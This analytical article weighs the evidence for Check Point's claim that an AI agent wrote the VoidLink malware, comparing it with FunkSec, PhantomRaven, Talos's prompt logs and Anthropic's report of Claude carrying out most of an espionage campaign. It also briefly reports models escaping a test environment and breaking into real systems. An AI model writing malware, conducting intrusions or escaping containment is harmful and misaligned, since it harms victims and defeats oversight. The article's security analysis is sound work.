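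These lapses are surprising if the developer belonged to a group that had been breaking into networks since 2019. They make more sense if the developer and the operators were different people, or if Check Point was looking at test builds of a version nobody had used yet.

### Later reports on the group and the developer

Little more about UAT-9921 has become public. In May 2026, Malpedia's *UAT-9921*, an entry in a reference library on malware, listed only two reports, one by Talos and one published a day later by Isovalent, a software company that Cisco owns. Malpedia gives "VoidLink Operator" as another name for the group and lists the use of AI programming tools among its characteristics. That treats the operators and the developer as the same people, which Talos had left open.

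Talos also found clear signs of a Windows version of the implant, but could not obtain a sample. Elastic's collection, published in March, includes a rootkit labelled "Ultimate Stealth v5" in its comments. It is unclear whether this rootkit is newer than the malware Check Point examined in December and January.

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the developer. Eli Smadja of Check Point told CTech that the person probably had ties to China, and the Chinese-language documents, comments and dashboard are consistent with that. They do not show where the developer was or who, if anyone, was paying for the work.

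## How confident Check Point was, and how its evidence compares with other cases

In January, Check Point was sure that AI had written VoidLink and less sure that one person had directed the work. By March it stated both as fact, without publishing new evidence for either. Its evidence was more direct than the evidence for most claims of AI-made malware, but outsiders could not check the most important part of it.

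### How the wording changed

Check Point made its main claims in the 20 January research report, the accompanying blog post and the 29 March digest.

| Claim | Report, January | Blog post, January | Digest, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the malware | "almost entirely", with "clear evidence" | "largely generated" | The AI agent "did the actual work" |
| One person directed it | "likely" | "what appears to be a single actor" | "authored by a single developer" |
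| The agent built it from the plans | "likely" | The developer "appears to have relied on AI" to guide testing and expansion | The agent "implemented the framework sprint by sprint" |
| Work began in late November | "likely" | Not stated | First implant "one week after development began" |
| It was the first such case | "first evidently documented case" | "one of the first known examples" | "first documented case" |

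In the opening summary of its January report, Check Point Research used both "almost entirely" and "predominantly" to describe the AI's share of the work on VoidLink. The two terms are not equivalent, since a program that is 60% the work of a model would fit only "predominantly". The company never published a measurement of the share, so both terms are judgements.

The hedge about the plans also limits how certain the claim about authorship can be. Check Point says an agent wrote the code by following the plans. If it only "likely" did so, the claim that AI wrote almost everything can be more certain than that only to the extent that AI might have written the code another way, such as through ordinary chat requests.

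In the digest, Check Point Research gave a firmer account than before but cited only the same leaked materials. Other companies had published relevant findings by then, but the digest mentions none of them. Elastic's rootkit files supported the claim that AI was used, while Talos's report of victims in September gave Check Point a reason to be less certain about when the project began. Neither provided much evidence that there was only one developer.

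Check Point may have learned more privately, or someone may have dropped the hedges when condensing a long report into a few paragraphs. Either way, the January wording better reflects what the published evidence supports.

### Words in place of probabilities

Check Point gave no numerical probability or formal confidence level for any of its claims. Sysdig had put the chance of AI assistance at 70–80%, and Talos used graded terms such as "medium confidence" for its conclusions about the group using VoidLink.

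Such grades usually describe how good the evidence is, which is separate from how probable the claim is. An analyst can think a claim likely on the basis of one doubtful source or ten good ones. Check Point's "likely" expresses only probability, and the company did not define the term.

The lack of numbers makes it hard to judge the whole story, which joins several uncertain claims. Suppose that "likely" meant 80% for each of the three claims that Check Point hedged in January: a single director, a late-November start and an agent working from the plans. If the claims were independent, the probability that all three are true would be

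0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

If the claims were all true or all false together, the chance that the full story is right would be 80%. The real claims are probably only partly linked, since a mistake about the start date would also cast some doubt on the rest. The 80% is invented, but the example shows why the full story is less certain than any one part of it.

### How the hedges disappeared in the press

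Some news reports presented the full story as settled. TechRadar's *Hackers have finally made sophisticated AI generated malware* says in its first point, without a "likely", that a single developer created VoidLink using an AI agent.

The same TechRadar article also understates Check Point's conclusion in one place. Check Point Research had written that VoidLink was "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack", meaning that AI had not carried out a break-in by itself. TechRadar wrote instead that VoidLink "isn't a fully AI generated malware", which is a claim about who wrote the code. A reader could end up too sure that a lone developer was responsible and mistaken about what Check Point thought the AI had done.

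Headlines are especially likely to leave out qualifications. In September 2026, the security company CrowdStrike wrote that the developer of another piece of malware, PhantomRaven, had "likely" used a language model. Waqas (2026) omitted "likely" from the title *CrowdStrike Links AI-Generated PhantomRaven Malware to Bug Bounty Hunter*.

### What does not depend on trusting Check Point

Check Point sells security products, and reports of a frightening new kind of malware help sell them. It ended its blog post by telling organisations they needed "prevention-first" strategies and tools that can "adapt at machine speed". This commercial interest is a good reason to separate what others can confirm from what they have to take on trust, though it does not show that the company exaggerated.

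The malware itself is well confirmed. Check Point published fingerprints of the files, and several other companies examined samples and found the cloud functions and rootkits it had described. Some AI involvement is also reasonably well supported without Check Point's evidence, because Sysdig reached its estimate before Check Point did and Elastic had source code of its own.

The instruction file, the plans, the starting date, the count of 88,000 lines and the rebuilding test all depend on Check Point's word. They are the basis for the claim that AI wrote nearly everything in about a week, which goes beyond the fairly ordinary claim that a malware developer used AI.

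Check Point corrected its published view after seven days, which counts a little in its favour. But the new account was much bigger news than the old one, so the company had very little to lose by making the correction.

### Cases that rest on the code

In its VoidLink report, Check Point Research contrasted the malware with an older case, FunkSec. FunkSec is a ransomware group, which encrypts victims' files and demands payment. It appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December. In *FunkSec* (January 2025), Check Point Research concluded that the group's tools were "likely AI-assisted".

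One reason was that the comments in the group's scripts were in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. Source code linked to the ransomware had similar comments. This contrast is better evidence than most signs of style because it compares the comments with the members' own writing, although code copied from another programmer could show it too.

Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, told Raconteur that the developer of FunkSec's ransomware had also confirmed to the company's researchers that the group used AI. Check Point has reported no such admission for VoidLink. FunkSec's admission is weaker evidence than one from most developers would be, because the group wanted attention. Check Point Research suspected that it had inflated its list of victims, and warned against judging ransomware groups by their own claims.

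Outsiders could examine FunkSec's programs. Check Point published the fingerprints of nine files, and eight of them also appear in Unit 42's August 2026 list of malware found on its customers' machines. Unit 42 also argued from speed, citing seven builds of the ransomware in six days. That is much weaker than the speed argument for VoidLink, because a programmer can change a few lines and compile a new build in minutes.

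For FunkSec, Check Point also published the folder path, containing a username, where somebody had compiled the ransomware. It has released nothing comparable for VoidLink.

CrowdStrike made a similar claim in late 2026 about PhantomRaven, malware that steals passwords and other secrets from programmers. Its operator distributed it through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion, held "with high confidence", that the developer "likely" wrote it with a language model. CrowdStrike therefore gave both a rough probability and a grade for its evidence.

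The evidence was "verbose comments, placeholder code, and statistical token-analysis patterns". As with VoidLink, the long comments and placeholders could also have come from a human programmer. Token analysis can be more objective because it measures how well a language model can predict the code, but its value depends on how often it wrongly flags similar human-written code.

CrowdStrike's claim is easier to check than Check Point's because the packages were public and JavaScript usually reaches users as readable text, including comments. Other companies have also studied the packages. For example, Mend.io's *PhantomRaven Wave 5* covers 33 from a later stage of the campaign. However, the packages fetched the harmful code from the operator's server, and two of the npm accounts are now gone, so anyone starting today would need copies that others had saved.

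The claim about PhantomRaven is also more modest. Its operator claimed to be a bug bounty hunter, someone companies pay for reporting security flaws. YesWeHack, a bug bounty platform, reported in 2026 that 91% of hunters use AI tools. Taken at face value, that puts the odds that a hunter uses AI at about 10 to 1, before anyone looks at the code. The figure is only a rough guide, because using AI to look for flaws is different from using it to write malware, and PhantomRaven dates from 2025. But showing that such a person had some help from a model takes far less evidence than showing that a model wrote a whole framework.

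### Cases that rest on records of AI use

Records of what people asked an AI to do, and what it did in reply, are more direct evidence than any feature of the code. AI companies have such records for their own products, but Check Point had none for VoidLink.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) relies on such records. It describes attackers who used AI to carry out break-ins, mostly with existing open-source tools rather than new malware. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, found about 30 targets, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

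Anthropic concluded that its coding agent, Claude Code, had done 80–90% of the tactical work independently. It based this on the volume and timing of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each step. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, and Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that the agent was sorting through stolen information itself rather than explaining it to a human reader.

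Like Check Point's, this argument relies on speed, but its measurements are much better because a provider can time requests on its own servers. Anthropic's estimate that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort is less reliable. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so its records left out anything the attackers did by hand or with other tools.

Anthropic's report gave outside researchers almost nothing to check. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as file fingerprints and server addresses, that let defenders look for an attack. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". Authorities and some of the affected organisations, which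 Anthropic had notified, may have been able to confirm parts of the report that the public could not.

SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* points out that the company did not explain how it made the connection. Check Point did not label its conclusion about VoidLink "high confidence", but it described its evidence in enough detail for readers to find the gaps.

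Some critics also argued that AI agents could not yet carry out long attacks without human input. That objection now looks much weaker. In August 2026, Cisco Talos pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face that models had escaped a test environment, combined several real vulnerabilities and broken into working systems. Those models were newer, so the incident doesn't show what Claude did in September 2025, and the critics' complaint about missing evidence still stands.

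Talos's own report from that month draws on prompt logs, the records of requests that some AI tools leave on a user's computer. Talos had collected many of these logs from attackers, including five sessions from an operation that sent bulk email to find out which addresses still worked. The operator often gave orders as short as "u do it", and the AI wrote the software and ran the servers. A substantial part of the AI's work in these sessions was fixing faults it had introduced earlier. The logs also show the operator noticing implausible statistics and telling the AI to find the cause.

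In another case, involving tools for stealing login details, Cisco Talos had evidence close to Check Point's. It had the operator's instruction and configuration files for the AI, the finished tools and their output, but no conversation between the operator and the AI. Talos still concluded that the operator had used AI to build the tools, and judged this person to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer. It had medium confidence that the operator spoke French, and set out the French notes behind this view. Check Point could likewise have given a confidence level for its claim about a single developer.

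| Case | Main evidence | Who saw it | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | Comments in code, the group's own statements | Check Point | Programs yes, private statements no |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Usage records | Anthropic | No |
| Bulk-email operation | Logs of five sessions | Cisco Talos | Only the parts Talos quoted |
| PhantomRaven | Comments, placeholders, token analysis | CrowdStrike | Largely, from copies of the packages |
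| VoidLink | Instruction file, plans, source code, file dates | Check Point | Samples yes, leaked plans no |

VoidLink's evidence shows more about how the malware was made than the code of FunkSec or PhantomRaven can, but it is less complete than Anthropic's records or the best of Talos's logs.

### Whether VoidLink was the first case

Whether VoidLink was first depends on how the category is defined. Check Point meant truly advanced malware written almost entirely by AI, with documentary evidence.

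By that definition, none of the other cases here came before VoidLink. Check Point Research judged FunkSec's author to be inexperienced, and found that the ransomware needlessly called the same functions several times. The campaign Anthropic described relied on existing tools. CrowdStrike published its conclusion about PhantomRaven eight months after Check Point's report on VoidLink.

Unit 42's wider collection of 405 samples contains no obvious rival to VoidLink either. Most were demonstrations, security tests or files submitted by researchers, and only 12 had appeared on customers' machines in the period Unit 42 checked, December 2024 to June 2025. But the collection covers only malware already associated with AI, so any cases that nobody has recognised would be missing from it.

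Check Point Research acknowledged this problem in January when it asked how many other frameworks built with AI had left no trace of it. VoidLink may be the first documented case mainly because its developer carelessly left evidence behind. There is also no agreed threshold for "truly advanced", and Sven Rath, who found the malware, thought it contained no new technique. The blog post's "one of the first known examples" is therefore the safest of the three versions of the claim.

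In March, Check Point also called the malware "deployment-ready", though its first report had described one feature as only partly built. Talos's report of victims is the best evidence that VoidLink was ready for use, but Check Point had not confirmed those victims, and they may have had an earlier version.

### Whether to assume AI involvement by default

The March digest gives analysts two versions of the same advice. In the summary, Check Point Research wrote that they should consider AI-assisted development "a possibility from the outset". Later it recommended treating AI involvement as a "default working assumption", even without visible signs. The second version is stronger, because analysts who follow it would presume AI involvement before finding evidence of it.

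By late 2026, the stronger version was reasonable if "involvement" means any help at all. Cisco Talos described attackers' use of AI as "exploding", and CrowdStrike (2026) called AI "embedded" across modern attackers' operations in the title of its annual threat hunting report. Both companies sell security products too, but ordinary programmers had also widely adopted coding agents, and malware developers use much the same tools.

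If AI use is common, a lack of visible signs should barely lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that AI was involved. Suppose 90% of new malware involves some AI, and the detector that Xu and colleagues tested works as well on malware as it did on ordinary code when it read only the code tokens. A file it did not flag would still have about a 90% chance of AI involvement.

The same assumption is of very little use in judging how much of the code a model wrote. An analyst who starts out 90% confident that AI gave some help has no reason to be equally confident that AI wrote almost all of the framework, or that a single developer made it. Those claims need their own evidence, such as plans, logs or reliable dates.

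The assumption may change little for network defenders. Unit 42 found that existing tools detected the AI-linked malware in its study the same way they detected other malware, because AI had changed how people wrote the code but not how it behaved. Its data from customers' machines ended in June 2025, so they do not cover VoidLink or other malware built with the newer agents.

The advice is more useful for identifying who is behind an attack. Analysts have often treated a large, polished and well-documented program as a sign of a team with money and time, and Check Point's first report on VoidLink leaned toward that conclusion. Coding agents have made that inference much less reliable. But well-funded groups use agents too, so a polished program is no better evidence of a lone developer.
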